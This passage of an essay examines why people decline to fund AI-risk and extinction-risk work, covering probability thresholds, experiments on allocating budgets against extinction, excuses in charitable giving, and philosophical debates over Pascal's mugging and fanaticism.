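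Sunstein argues that how people respond to small probabilities depends on emotion. When people picture a dreadful outcome, they stop attending to its probability and demand protection as if it were likely. He called this "probability neglect", a term Kruel used to mean nearly the reverse. Sunstein drew on an experiment in which people would pay only a little more to avoid a near-certain electric shock than to avoid an improbable one, but the amount they would pay to avoid losing money depended heavily on the odds.

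### A cut-off applied to AI

Suppose some people do ignore chances below a cut-off, and that they use the same cut-off for the end of the world as for a game for a few euros. This is generous to Kruel, because Neugebauer expects the cut-off to vary with the stakes. Published estimates of the baseline risk lie both above and below cut-offs of 1 in 32 (about 3 per cent) and 1 in 64 (about 1.6 per cent). Yudkowsky's 5 per cent would count with a cut-off of 1 in 32, but not with the 1 in 16 (about 6 per cent) that Kruel quoted.

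The chance that one donor's contribution makes the difference, however, is one in a billion, which is below every threshold that anyone proposed for the Petersburg gamble, including Daniel Bernoulli's 1 in 100,000. Even the whole billion-dollar programme, with its 1-in-1,000 chance of success, would fall below a threshold of 1 in 32. A threshold could therefore explain why someone who takes the danger seriously still gives nothing. No experiment here tests that directly, because the insurance buyers got complete protection for their money. Some of the people who overpaid may have been buying peace of mind, which a one-in-a-billion chance of making a difference is unlikely to provide.

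### Saving attention

Ignoring small chances can be sensible, because nobody has time to look into all of them. In *Neglecting Disaster*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) use this idea to explain why people go without insurance even when it is cheap. People in their model want to maximise expected utility, but finding out the true probability of a rare event takes effort, so they investigate only when the expected loss is large enough to justify it. If investigating a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 10,000 dollars takes 50 dollars' worth of time, it isn't worth doing, because the expected loss is only 10 dollars.

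Baez also cited a lack of time. He accepted that some charities probably offered a small chance of doing far more good, but said finding one he trusted would take a while and he hadn't done the work. He thought it sensible to put off weighing options with a very low chance of success.

This argument supports a threshold on probability multiplied by stakes, rather than on probability alone. If the possible loss in the example is 10 million dollars, the expected loss is 10,000 dollars, so the 50 dollars are well spent. The economist Paul Samuelson, whom Neugebauer quotes, thought it reasonable to ignore the small chance of finding a dollar on the way to work, but not the small chance of a great disaster. An evaluator can also investigate a charity once for thousands of donors, leaving each with little to do. Lack of time is a good reason to postpone a decision about AI risk work or rely on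 someone else's judgement, but a weak reason to treat the chance of success as zero.

### Splitting one risk into many

Critics of Bernoulli's idea recognised long ago that a fixed cut-off also leads people to ignore small probabilities that together exceed it. Suppose AI could cause extinction in ten mutually exclusive ways, each with a 1 per cent chance. A person with a cut-off of 1 in 64 who considers them one by one drops all ten and concludes that there is no risk. She takes the same danger seriously if someone describes it as a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

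A long-term risk can also be divided into yearly risks. A house with a 1-in-100 chance of flooding each year has a 26 per cent chance of flooding at least once in 30 years. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, suggest that showing people the total risk over a longer period could lead more of them to protect themselves, for example by buying flood insurance.

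Donations divide in the same way. Suppose a million people could fund a programme with equal gifts, and the programme has a 10 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the effect is proportional to the spending, each gift has a one-in-ten-million chance of making the difference. Under a rule of ignoring chances below 1 in 32, a government that could fund the whole programme should take it seriously, but each donor should ignore the appeal. If all the donors follow the rule, they give up a 10 per cent chance of preventing the catastrophe, even though that chance is well above the cut-off.

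A defender of the cut-off could reply that donors should apply it to the programme as a whole. That avoids the absurd result, but then the smallness of a single gift is no longer a reason to refuse. The donor needs evidence about how likely the whole programme is to work.

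## How people divide a budget against extinction when the odds are given

Someone who doubts all published estimates of AI risk has a reason not to act on them. If such doubt were the only cause of poor responses to catastrophic risk, people should respond well when told the odds. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) came close to testing this in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*. They asked 2,072 Americans to imagine running an organisation that works to prevent human extinction, and to divide a hypothetical 100 million dollars among three independent threats. The instructions stated how likely each disaster was and how much the money would reduce its probability, so participants did not have to estimate either.

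### Why the chances of survival multiply

Humanity survives only if it escapes every disaster. If the disasters are independent, its chance of survival is the product of its chances of escaping each one. For example, if it has a 90 per cent chance of escaping each of two disasters, it has an 81 per cent chance of escaping both.

This makes it easy to pick the wrong threat to work on. In an example from the paper, humanity has a 4 per cent chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40 per cent chance of surviving another, so its chance of surviving both is 1.6 per cent. The organisation can raise the 4 per cent to 9 or the 40 per cent to 80. Raising the 4 to 9 helps more because it more than doubles the chance of surviving both, to 3.6 per cent (9 per cent of 40 per cent), while raising the 40 to 80 doubles it to 3.2 per cent (4 per cent of 80 per cent). But the second option looks far better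 because it adds 40 percentage points instead of 5.

Elga and colleagues define a risk's "addressability" as the improvement in its survival probability that money can buy. Their optimal rule divides each risk's survival probability by its addressability and funds the risk with the lowest ratio first. Suppose that each improvement in the example would take the whole 100 million dollars, and that smaller sums have proportionally smaller effects. The ratios are then 4/5 = 0.8 for the deadlier catastrophe and 40/40 = 1 for the other, so the director starts with the deadlier one. After 20 million dollars, its survival chance is 5 per cent and its ratio is also 1. She then splits the remaining 80 million evenly, which keeps the ratios equal. She spends 60 million in total on the deadlier catastrophe and 40 million on the other, which raises the survival chances to 7 and 56 per cent and the overall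 chance to 3.92 per cent. A third threat with a much higher ratio would get nothing.

The multiplication also lowers the expected number of lives saved by the 1,000-dollar donation. That number was 8 on the assumption that nothing else would kill everyone, and it would fall to 7.2 if other dangers had a 10 per cent chance of doing so first.

### Too even a split

For their first experiment, Elga and colleagues recruited 1,199 people online and kept the 783 who finished and passed an attention check. Each completed 6 of 120 tasks and explained their choices in writing.

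On average, participants spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is 0 when one risk gets everything and about 1.10 when three risks get equal shares. Entropy averaged 1.03 for the participants' allocations and 0.83 for the optimal ones. Some of the gap may come from averaging over people, because two people who each put everything on a different risk look, on average, like two people who split the money.

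Participants also gave too little weight to how likely each disaster was. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple formula in which a risk gets more money if humanity is less likely to survive it and if money reduces it more, with a separate weight for each consideration. The weight on survival was 0.97 for participants' allocations and 3.63 for the optimal ones. Participants came much closer to the optimum on addressability, or how much money reduces a risk, with a weight of 2.39 compared with 2.98.

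Kruel thought that people ignore disasters that seem too improbable. These participants made almost the opposite mistake by giving too little to the disasters most likely to happen. Elga and colleagues also found that the allocations did not fit a rule of simply adding up the survival chances, which would put the whole budget on the risk with the highest addressability.

Spreading money is often sensible outside the experiment, because the first million dollars spent on a problem usually achieves more than the hundredth. Participants were told that every dollar achieved the same, but anyone who carried over the usual assumption would have divided the budget more evenly than the optimal rule does. Doubt about the stated numbers would be a weaker reason to spread the money. If the errors for one risk are unrelated to the errors for the others, and every dollar still achieves the same, the best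 split depends only on the average estimates, however uncertain they are.

The mistake also matters less when survival is likely. Suppose humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving one danger and a 99 per cent chance of surviving another. One extra percentage point multiplies the overall chance of survival by 1.011 if added to the first and 1.010 if added to the second, so a director who looked only at the points added would choose almost perfectly. The researchers drew their survival chances at random from nearly the whole range between 1 and 99 per cent, so their tasks included cases where survival was far less likely than in this example.

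### Doing the arithmetic for them

Participants may have gone wrong because they found the ratio hard to work out. In a second experiment, Elga and colleagues gave new participants the same tasks in two other wordings. One group (797 people after exclusions) read how much the money would raise the chance of avoiding each disaster, rather than how much it would lower the chance of disaster, as in the original wording. The other group (492 people after exclusions) also saw the factor by which the whole budget would multiply each of these chances. In the example above, those factors are 2.25 for the deadlier catastrophe and 2 for the other, so a participant can see which should come first without calculating.

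Neither wording helped. The fitted weight on survival was 0.34 in the first group and 0.40 in the second, both further from the optimum than in the original experiment. The correlation between average and optimal allocations was 0.52 in both groups, down from 0.74 in the original experiment. The paper's t-tests found no difference in average allocations between wordings, but they couldn't have found one, because three shares of a single budget always average a third. A regression designed for shares also found no significant effect of wording.

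The multiplying factors seem to have confused people. Of the participants given them, 59 per cent failed the attention check, compared with about a third of everyone else. Those who passed were presumably more careful than average, but they still divided the money badly. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete plans, each labelled with its estimated reduction in the overall risk of extinction. In the example, a director would see that the best split cuts the risk by 2.32 percentage points, while spending everything against the less deadly catastrophe cuts it by 1.6.

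The experiments show that people can respond poorly to extinction risks even when they don't doubt the odds. They show much less about why people decline to fund AI risk work. Participants had to spend the whole budget on preventing extinction, so they could not keep the money or give it to a hospital. How well they divided the 100 million dollars therefore doesn't show whether they would choose to donate. The threats were also abstract, and the researchers did not test responses to AI separately.

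### Extinction against schools and hospitals

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) let people choose other priorities, although participants supplied most of the probabilities themselves. In a survey of 185 Americans, the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 per cent. Asked how high that chance would have to be for prevention to become society's very highest priority, they gave a median answer of 30 per cent. In China, 143 people gave medians of 15 and 40 per cent.

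These thresholds are much too high to be the cut-off of around 1 in 32 that Neugebauer found in coin games. The Americans did not dismiss a 5 per cent chance, either. Their median answer was that the world should spend 11 per cent of its income on reducing extinction risks, against the 2 per cent they thought it spent. But they did not have to give anything up to choose that figure. When another 251 Americans ranked eight social issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

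Coleman and colleagues tried to lower the threshold by getting people to think about scale. They asked half of 1,000 Americans to first consider a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. Someone who only counts lives would set the threshold for extinction about 8,000 times lower than for the city. The exercise reduced the median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but it made no clear difference to priorities. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour ordinary issues) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), people who had considered the city averaged 0.64 and the others 0.54.

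Another experiment, with 568 participants, tested whether people simply didn't know how to calculate expected value. Some participants took a 10-to-15-minute course that taught them to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size, and 85 per cent of those who took it solved at least two of three practice problems afterwards. Their average priority was almost the same as that of people who had not taken the course (−0.69 compared with −0.68). The course did lower the median estimate of extinction risk, from 12 to 5 per cent.

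People don't seem to derive their priorities from the probabilities they state. Coleman and colleagues allow that participants may have failed to apply the course to extinction, or may already have been reasoning in roughly that way. A high threshold is not necessarily irrational, because it concerns the baseline risk rather than the difference that money would make. In the first American survey, 92 per cent thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly. But when the 251 respondents rated how much various actors could do, on a scale from 1 to 7, governments averaged 5.78, non-profit organisations 3.90 and typical citizens 3.04. Someone with those beliefs could want the government to act and still see little point in donating.

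### Risk and ambiguity as excuses

Participants in these surveys were not spending their own money. When people decide whether to give away their own money, they may use uncertainty as an excuse to keep it. *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (Exley, 2016) reports an experiment designed to separate this motive from an ordinary dislike of risk.

She worked with 100 students at Stanford and tried to find, for each, the donation to the American Red Cross that the student valued as highly as 10 dollars in cash. It averaged 17.30 dollars among the 57 students in her main analysis. She then asked students to choose between lotteries and certain payments. Some lotteries paid the student the 10 dollars and others paid the Red Cross the matching donation, with a stated chance of between 5 and 95 per cent, and otherwise paid nothing. In some choices the certain payment went to the same recipient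 as the lottery, so students did not have to choose between themselves and the charity. In others, it went to the other recipient.

A 5 per cent risk that the Red Cross would get nothing reduced the value students placed on a donation by 8 per cent when only the charity's money was at stake. The same risk reduced it by 32 per cent when the students could take cash for themselves instead.

Students also became more tolerant of risk when that gave them a reason to favour themselves. At even odds, when they didn't have to choose between themselves and the Red Cross, they valued lotteries for either at about half the certain amount. When they did have to choose, they valued their own lotteries at about 60 per cent and the charity's at about 40. Distrust of the Red Cross might explain the low value of the risky donations, but it can't explain why students valued their own lotteries more. Exley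 found the same pattern in a smaller study, where 44 students chose between money for themselves and money for an anonymous partner.

Ambiguity can serve the same purpose. In *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior* (Haisley and Weber, 2010), one player chose between a fairly equal division of money and an unfair one. The unfair division was less generous and made the other player's payment depend on a lottery with a probability of one half. Players chose it more often when the lottery was ambiguous than when they knew the probability, even though the real odds were the same. They also overestimated what the other player would get. An earlier version, *Favorable Interpretations of Ambiguity and Unstable Preferences for Fairness* (Haisley and Weber, 2005), reports that they overestimated even though they were paid for accurate estimates.

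People usually dislike ambiguity, so these players seem to have become optimistic about it because optimism let them keep more. The effect disappeared when they had to stick to the attitude towards ambiguity they had held before it could serve as an excuse. A reluctant donor could similarly use the vagueness of AI risk to tell herself that things will probably turn out fine. Like Exley's students, she could also dwell on the chance that her donation will achieve nothing.

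Still, excuses had a limited effect in Exley's main analysis. With an excuse available, the 5 per cent risk reduced a donation to 68 per cent of its certain value, compared with 92 per cent without one. That loss of about a quarter would matter only to someone who was already close to refusing. Excuses may have more influence when the chance of success is one in a billion, but her students never faced odds that low.

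### How bad extinction seems

People can also agree on all the odds and disagree about what is at stake. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, asking people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked these participants whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. People who choose the second difference regard extinction as uniquely bad, since they think losing the last fifth of humanity is worse than losing the first four-fifths.

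Some participants answered without further information. The researchers reminded others that survivors could recover and that humanity might have a long future. They told a third group that the survivors' descendants would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Who answered | No prompt | Reminder of the long-term future | Promise of a very good future |
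|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| American public | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | not asked | 77% |
| People whose top cause was reducing existential risk | 86% | not asked | 95% |

The unprompted majority were right if the measure is the number of deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the lesser catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and extinction kills another 1.6 billion, so the first difference is greater. Schubert and colleagues think most people focus on the victims. When they described the death of zebras instead of humans, the share of Britons who found extinction uniquely bad rose to 44 per cent.

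The bottom row fits the idea that people work on preventing extinction because they value the future highly. But it covers only 65 people, recruited through effective altruism newsletters and similar groups, and they may have learned this view from the community after joining it.

Some versions of the expected-value argument depend less on these values than others. In the 1,000-dollar example, the AI programme beats the health charity even for a donor who cares nothing for future generations. If the programme had a hundredth of the effect, that donor should prefer the charity. A donor who also counts everyone who might live later could still choose the AI programme, even if both donors agree on every probability.

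### Odds from the person asking for money

People might remain quite reluctant to give even when they know the odds. Forty-two of Exley's 100 students would not give up 10 dollars even for a certain donation of 30 dollars to the Red Cross, and she left them out of her main analysis. Uncertainty about whether the money would arrive could not have been their reason, though some may have preferred another charity. None of these experiments offered people a real choice about funding AI risk work, so we don't know how much reluctance would remain in that case.

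Outside the laboratory, the odds usually come from someone with a stake in them. Exley's students could trust that a stated 95 per cent chance was accurate, so when they paid only 6.80 dollars for a donation they valued at 10, they seem to have used the risk as an excuse to give less. A donor who hears the same figure from a charity may have good grounds to think the true chance is nearer 68 per cent, in which case 6.80 dollars is what expected value recommends.

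## Pascal's mugging and whether refusing to pay is rational

In the blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) describes a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if he doesn't get it, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill an enormous number of people. He offers no evidence, and almost everyone would refuse to pay. But he might conceivably be telling the truth, and if the number he names is large enough, even that remote possibility gives paying the higher expected value.

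Yudkowsky would also refuse to pay the mugger. He wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars. In 2011, Kruel used nearly the same words about people who decline to fund AI risk work. If the two refusals are alike, a good reason for refusing the mugger might also be a good reason for declining to fund that work.

### A promise that outgrows the doubt

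*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story as a dialogue between a mugger and Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that people should bet on God's existence because the possible reward is infinite. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to pay Pascal back more tomorrow if Pascal hands over his wallet tonight. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal still refuses. The wallet holds 10 livres, and he doubts that the mugger even owns 20,000, so he finds the bigger promise less believable than the smaller one.

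The mugger then claims that he can grant any finite amount of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that he has this power and will keep any promise, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion, or 1 in 10^16. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and he values every extra day equally. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion days:

10^18 days × 1/10^16 = 100 days

Pascal gives up one day for an expected 100, and hands over his wallet.

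A lower probability would not have protected Pascal. If he had said 1 in 10^20, the mugger could have promised 10^22 days, and the expected value would again be 100 days. Pascal's mistake, if he made one, was to give every possible promise the same probability. He would be safe if the probability he assigned fell as fast as the promise grew. For example, if he gave a promise of N days a 1 in 10N chance, every promise would have an expected value of a tenth of a day.

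Yudkowsky gave a reason to think that doubt about a promise cannot always grow as fast as the promise does. In one formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis loses half its probability for every extra bit of information needed to describe it, and some gigantic numbers have very short descriptions. Suppose that changing the promise from 10^18 days to 10^(10^18) days takes 50 more bits. The probability falls by a factor of about 10^15, while the number of days grows from 19 digits to about a billion billion digits. The number in the threat from Yudkowsky's stranger was far larger still, yet mathematicians can write it as 3↑↑↑↑3.

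One commenter under the post replied that the stranger might just as easily kill the people because he got the money, so the two possibilities cancel out. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance. With stakes this large, even a slight tendency to honesty is enough to favor paying. A third objected that anyone could then control him by naming a big enough number. That worry is sensible for most people, but it wouldn't persuade Pascal, because he expects to gain 99 days each time he gives up his wallet.

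### Lives in the far future

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, applied similar arithmetic to real dangers that threaten the entire future of humanity, known as existential risks. He estimated that a civilisation spread among the stars could support at least 10^52 human lives in digital form, and gave this estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being correct. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 100 billion times as much as a billion lives (quoted in Tarsney, 2023, *Against Anti-Fanaticism*).

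A billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is 1 in 10^20, so his inputs give:

10^52 lives × 1/100 × 1/10^20 = 10^30 lives

His stated result is only 10^20 lives, ten billion times less. The discrepancy does not matter here because either total far exceeds the number of people alive. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the same reduction in risk saves less than a ten-billionth of a life. The conclusion therefore depends entirely on future people, unlike the 1,000-dollar example, where the donation saves 8 existing lives in expectation.

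The mugger chooses his promises to overcome his victim's doubts, but Bostrom did not choose 10^52 to overcome a reader's. He also used a tiny reduction in risk to illustrate how much is at stake, not to estimate what any programme achieves, so we can't infer from it whether a donation to AI risk work has similarly small odds of success.

Philosophers call the principle behind such choices fanaticism. It holds that for any sure good, and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) describes a donor with $2,000 who can either buy bed nets that will certainly save one life or fund research that might let minds live on indefinitely in the distant future. A fanatic funds the research if the prize is large enough, even if the chance of success is 1 in 10^100. An anti-fanatic holds that rationality sometimes requires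 choosing the sure good, however large the prize.

### Ways to keep the wallet

Pascal could treat every probability below some threshold as zero, as Nicholas Bernoulli proposed for the Petersburg gamble. But such a threshold is arbitrary, and whether a risk falls below it depends on how people divide up the risk. Tarsney points out that it also doesn't exclude small changes to large probabilities. A voter, for example, usually adds a minute amount to a candidate's chance of, say, 50 per cent. Similarly, a donor might lower the probability of extinction from 10 per cent to 9.9999999 per cent. Extinction and survival are both far too probable to ignore, so the threshold gives the donor no reason to refuse, and she would need a rule against counting small differences in probability instead.

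A more refined rule ignores only the best and worst possible outcomes, up to a total probability of perhaps 0.01 per cent at each end. Dividing a risk into many unlikely scenarios no longer makes it disappear, but the donor still has to count a tiny reduction in a 10 per cent risk.

Alternatively, Pascal could hold that there is a limit to how good an outcome can be. If nothing could be worth more than a million happy days, a 1-in-10^16 chance of any reward would be worth at most a ten-billionth of a day. Kosonen, in *Tiny probabilities of great value*, notes that standard formal derivations of expected utility theory usually require such a limit. She also warns that a very high limit can still lead to choices that seem fanatical. With a limit of 10^20 days, for example, Pascal would still accept the mugger's original offer.

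A low ceiling on the value of an outcome stops the mugger, but it also makes saving a life count for less when the world is already going well. Tarsney shows that this can make small reductions in extinction risk more attractive. Suppose the ceiling is 1, extinction scores 0, a flourishing future scores 0.999999, and the chance of extinction is 1 per cent. A sure benefit, such as saving a life, can add at most 0.000001 to the flourishing future. If it adds 0.0001 in the world that goes extinct, its expected value is at most about 0.000002. Cutting the chance of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.999 per cent is worth about 0.00001, five times as much.

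Pascal's remaining option is to be especially sceptical of claims that one person has enormous influence. In an October 2007 comment quoted in Wikipedia's article *Pascal's mugging*, Hanson noted that people had been discussing a low prior probability (the probability someone assigns before seeing a particular piece of evidence) for situations in which many people get hurt. In one version, the prior chance of being able to affect N lives is about 1 in N, so the mugger gains nothing by promising more. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell proposed a different discount, based on how unreliable an estimate is.

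Such a penalty can make people too hard to persuade. Suppose the mugger claims power over 10^52 lives and supports this by correctly predicting 173 tosses of a fair coin. A liar would manage this by luck about once in 10^52 attempts. Yet under the penalty, even if Pascal could rule out trickery, he should think the claim only about as likely to be true as false. Someone who really had that much influence might never find enough evidence to believe it. Yudkowsky had a similar worry about penalising hypotheses that take a lot of computation. This would defeat the mugger, but it would also favour the theory that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop.

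### The devil's offers

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas devised a case, which Kosonen retells, to show what refusing long shots commits people to. A woman has one year left to live. The devil offers to replace it with a 99.9 per cent chance of ten happy years and a 0.1 per cent chance of immediate death. She accepts. He then offers a hundred years, but at 0.999 times her previous chance of survival. He keeps making offers, each time multiplying the years by ten and her chance of getting them by 0.999.

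| Offers accepted | Happy years if she survives | Chance that she survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Every offer looks good, since it multiplies her possible lifespan by ten and barely lowers her chance of survival. If she accepts them all, she is reckless and will almost certainly die. If she stops at some point, she is timid, because from then on no number of extra years can make up for a tiny fall in that chance. If she prefers each gamble to the one before but prefers her original year to the final gamble, her preferences are intransitive. These are the only possibilities if she can compare all the gambles.

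Timidity looks better or worse depending on where she stops. Suppose she maximises expected years but ignores chances below 1 in 32, the cut-off that Neugebauer inferred from coin games. She accepts 3,464 offers, which leaves her with a 3.125 per cent chance of survival and about a 97 per cent chance of dying at once. She refuses the next offer, however many years it promises, because it would lower her chance of survival to 3.122 per cent, which she treats as zero.

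A ceiling can produce a more sensible result. Let n years be worth n/(n + 1,000), so that no lifespan is worth more than 1. The woman now stops after six offers, with a 99.4 per cent chance of a million happy years. A longer life could raise the value of surviving by at most 0.1 per cent, which would not quite offset another fall in her chance of surviving. Many people would be happy to stop there. Wilkinson grants that someone might consider this a minor drawback of avoiding fanaticism, and he puts more weight on arguments about the distant past.

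### Ancient Egypt

If value has a ceiling, the value of helping people today depends on how much good the world already contains, including good from thousands of years ago. Suppose a world with T units of good is worth T/(T + 1,000). A safe policy adds 100 units for certain, and a gamble has a 1 per cent chance of adding 100,000. If the rest of history contains no good, the safe policy is worth about 0.09 and the gamble about 0.01. If the past contains a million units, the gamble is worth about nine times as much as the safe policy. Whether to gamble today may therefore depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, even though nobody can help them now, which Wilkinson finds absurd.

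A rule that only ignores small probabilities avoids this problem when the past is known, but not when it is uncertain, as an example adapted from Kosonen shows. A safe policy creates one happy life, while a gamble has a 2 per cent chance of creating 99 and otherwise creates none. Someone who ignores probabilities below 1 in 32 prefers the safe policy. Now suppose she is unsure how many happy lives there are on a distant planet. There are none if the gamble would succeed. Otherwise there are between 1 and 98, and each number has an overall probability of 1 per cent. The table adds those lives to the ones she creates.

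| Total happy lives | Chance with the safe policy | Chance with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| Each number from 2 to 98 | 1% | 1% |
| 99 | 1% | 2% |

The only difference between the gamble and the safe policy is that the gamble moves a 1 per cent chance from a total of 1 to a total of 99, so it is clearly better. Yet if she leaves out the planet, which she cannot affect, she chooses the safe policy. The same construction works for a 2-in-a-million chance of creating 999,999 lives, and for far smaller chances.

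In this example, the number of distant lives is linked to the result of the gamble. Wilkinson derives the same conflict without any link, if the uncertainty about distant events is wide enough. He then imagines that this uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley, and that years of archaeology could resolve it. An anti-fanatic may have to prefer the gamble now, even though she knows she would prefer the safe policy whatever the archaeologists found.

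### A circle of small steps

To refuse in cases like voting and extinction, an anti-fanatic has to ignore small differences in probability. She must always prefer some sure improvement to a small enough shift of probability from a bad outcome to a good one, however much better the good outcome is. Tarsney proves that this makes her preferences circular. The table shows a small version of his proof, with four equally likely cases and years of happy life as the prizes.

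| Option | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After step 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| After step 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| After step 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| After step 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each step adds one year in every case and then takes five years away in a single case. Nobody would ignore a 1-in-4 chance of such a loss. But suppose there are a million cases, and she starts with 1,000,001 years in each. Each step now adds a year in every case and has only a one-in-a-million chance of taking away 1,000,001 years. If she ignores probabilities that small, she takes every step and ends with exactly 1,000,000 years. Her preferences are then circular, because she preferred taking each step to stopping but prefers the option she started with to the final one, which leaves her a year worse off for certain.

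Tarsney considers this a serious problem, though he doesn't rule out accepting it. Someone who ignores only differences below 1 in 10^15 would need at least 10^15 steps to complete the circle. He also doesn't conclude that everyone must be a fanatic. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should allow some options to be incomparable, so that rationality doesn't require preferring either one. A person could then keep accepting sure gains for a long time, provided she stopped before her choices added up to a certain loss. On this view she can rationally refuse the mugger, but she cannot claim that rationality requires everyone else to refuse too.

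### Trouble for fanatics

The philosopher Bradley Monton defends ignoring small probabilities because people live only once. His argument, which Wilkinson summarises, resembles Baez's point about unrepeatable bets, since nobody lives long enough to meet 10^16 muggers. The argument is strong when people are choosing for themselves, but Wilkinson replies that how well the whole world goes depends on the choices of countless people, so across all those choices even very long shots may succeed. This reply fits a world of many separate gambles better than extinction, which can happen only once however many people donate.

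Nicholas Smith, who also defends discounting, argues that people with limited time cannot calculate with perfect precision, so any practical rule must have a margin of error. The rule that people may ignore outcomes with zero probability would then also cover outcomes with probabilities close to zero. Wilkinson objects that the margin would need a margin of its own, and so on, until people could ignore everything.

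Fanatics face problems of their own. Kosonen describes one who owns a ticket for a St. Petersburg gamble whose prizes are happy lives, plus one extra life whatever the outcome. Any result she gets will be finite, so once she learns it, she will pay 100 dollars to exchange it for a fresh ticket, whose expected value is infinite even without the extra life. She can foresee this, so she pays 50 dollars beforehand to commit herself to keeping the original ticket. She could have kept it for nothing by turning down both offers.

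Infinite games also cause trouble for the principles that Wilkinson uses. Suppose one coin decides two Petersburg games, one here and one on a distant planet, and each pays 8 lives after three tosses, for a total of 16. Now replace both with slightly worse games, whose possible prizes are all one life lower. A second coin can link these so that one pays 1 life and the other pays 15, which again makes 16, and the totals match for any number of tosses. Each new game is worse by itself, but the new pair is exactly as good as the old one. So two attractive principles cannot both be true in general. One is that better prizes at the same odds make a gamble better, and the other is that people can ignore distant uncertainty they cannot affect. Kosonen leaves open whether infinite games have any bearing on finite choices. She also reports that Wilkinson has since defended a narrower principle, which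 covers only unrelated gambles and avoids the contradiction.

Her survey includes two further options. The first is to disregard whatever one knows will not happen. This fits the common reaction that the mugger is obviously lying, but it doesn't help a donor who only suspects that a research programme will fail. The second is to rule out a gamble only when another has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. This rule often lets people refuse long shots, but uncertainty about the rest of the universe can make a long shot win this comparison, as in the example of the distant planet. Wilkinson cites Tarsney's argument that this happens in many cases with chances as low as one in a billion, and probably much lower.

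### Planning for the next mugger

Pascal may also be bad at estimating such small probabilities. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him that a gang of muggers is targeting people who maximise expected value, and asks how he plans to respond to the next one. If Pascal trusted his future estimates, he should plan to accept every offer that looks profitable. But he will have to judge a stranger's honesty in a dark alley, and a small misjudgement could make a bad deal look good.

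In Russell's first model, half of the muggers have a 1-in-10^16 chance of being honest and the other half a 1-in-10^20 chance. Pascal cannot tell the two groups apart, so the average chance that a mugger is honest is about 1 in 2 × 10^16 whatever he guesses. The mugger asks for his estimate and promises just enough to make the deal worth 1.5 days by that estimate, in exchange for a wallet worth one day.

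| Pascal's estimate | Days promised | What the deal seems worth | What it is worth on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10^16 | 1.5 × 10^16 | 1.5 days | 0.75 days |
| 1 in 10^20 | 1.5 × 10^20 | 1.5 days | about 7,500 days |

Pascal should plan to refuse the first deal, even though it will look like a 50 per cent profit when the time comes. Refusing has the higher expected value once he allows for his own mistakes. But he should accept the second deal, from the mugger he trusts less. He probably trusts that mugger too little, and his distrust has led the mugger to promise far more. Bostrom's original offer would also still succeed, because it seemed worth 100 days and halving that leaves 50.

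Pascal would have to be more prone to overestimating probabilities to justify refusing such offers. Russell suggests that people may be as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low. Such guesses are too high on average, because the high ones miss by more than the low ones. The average of 10^-16, 10^-15 and 10^-14, for example, is 3.7 × 10^-15, nearly four times the middle value. In Russell's second model, the true probabilities centre on 10^-16 with a standard deviation of two powers of ten, and Pascal's errors have a standard deviation of three. Russell calculates that Pascal should divide an estimate of 10^-12 by 225, and so refuse an offer of a 100-fold return but accept a 1,000-fold one. Pascal should multiply an estimate of 10^-20 by about 1,500.

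These factors do not seem to follow from the model. If the power of ten is normally distributed with mean m and variance s², the average probability is about 10^(m + 1.15s²). For an estimate of 10^-12, m is about −14.8 and s² is about 2.8. The average is then about 2.6 × 10^-12, so Pascal should raise his estimate slightly. A 225-fold discount would apply only if he estimated about 10^-8. The general pattern still holds, including the odd result that he should turn away some muggers who seem unusually honest and pay the ones who seem unusually dishonest.

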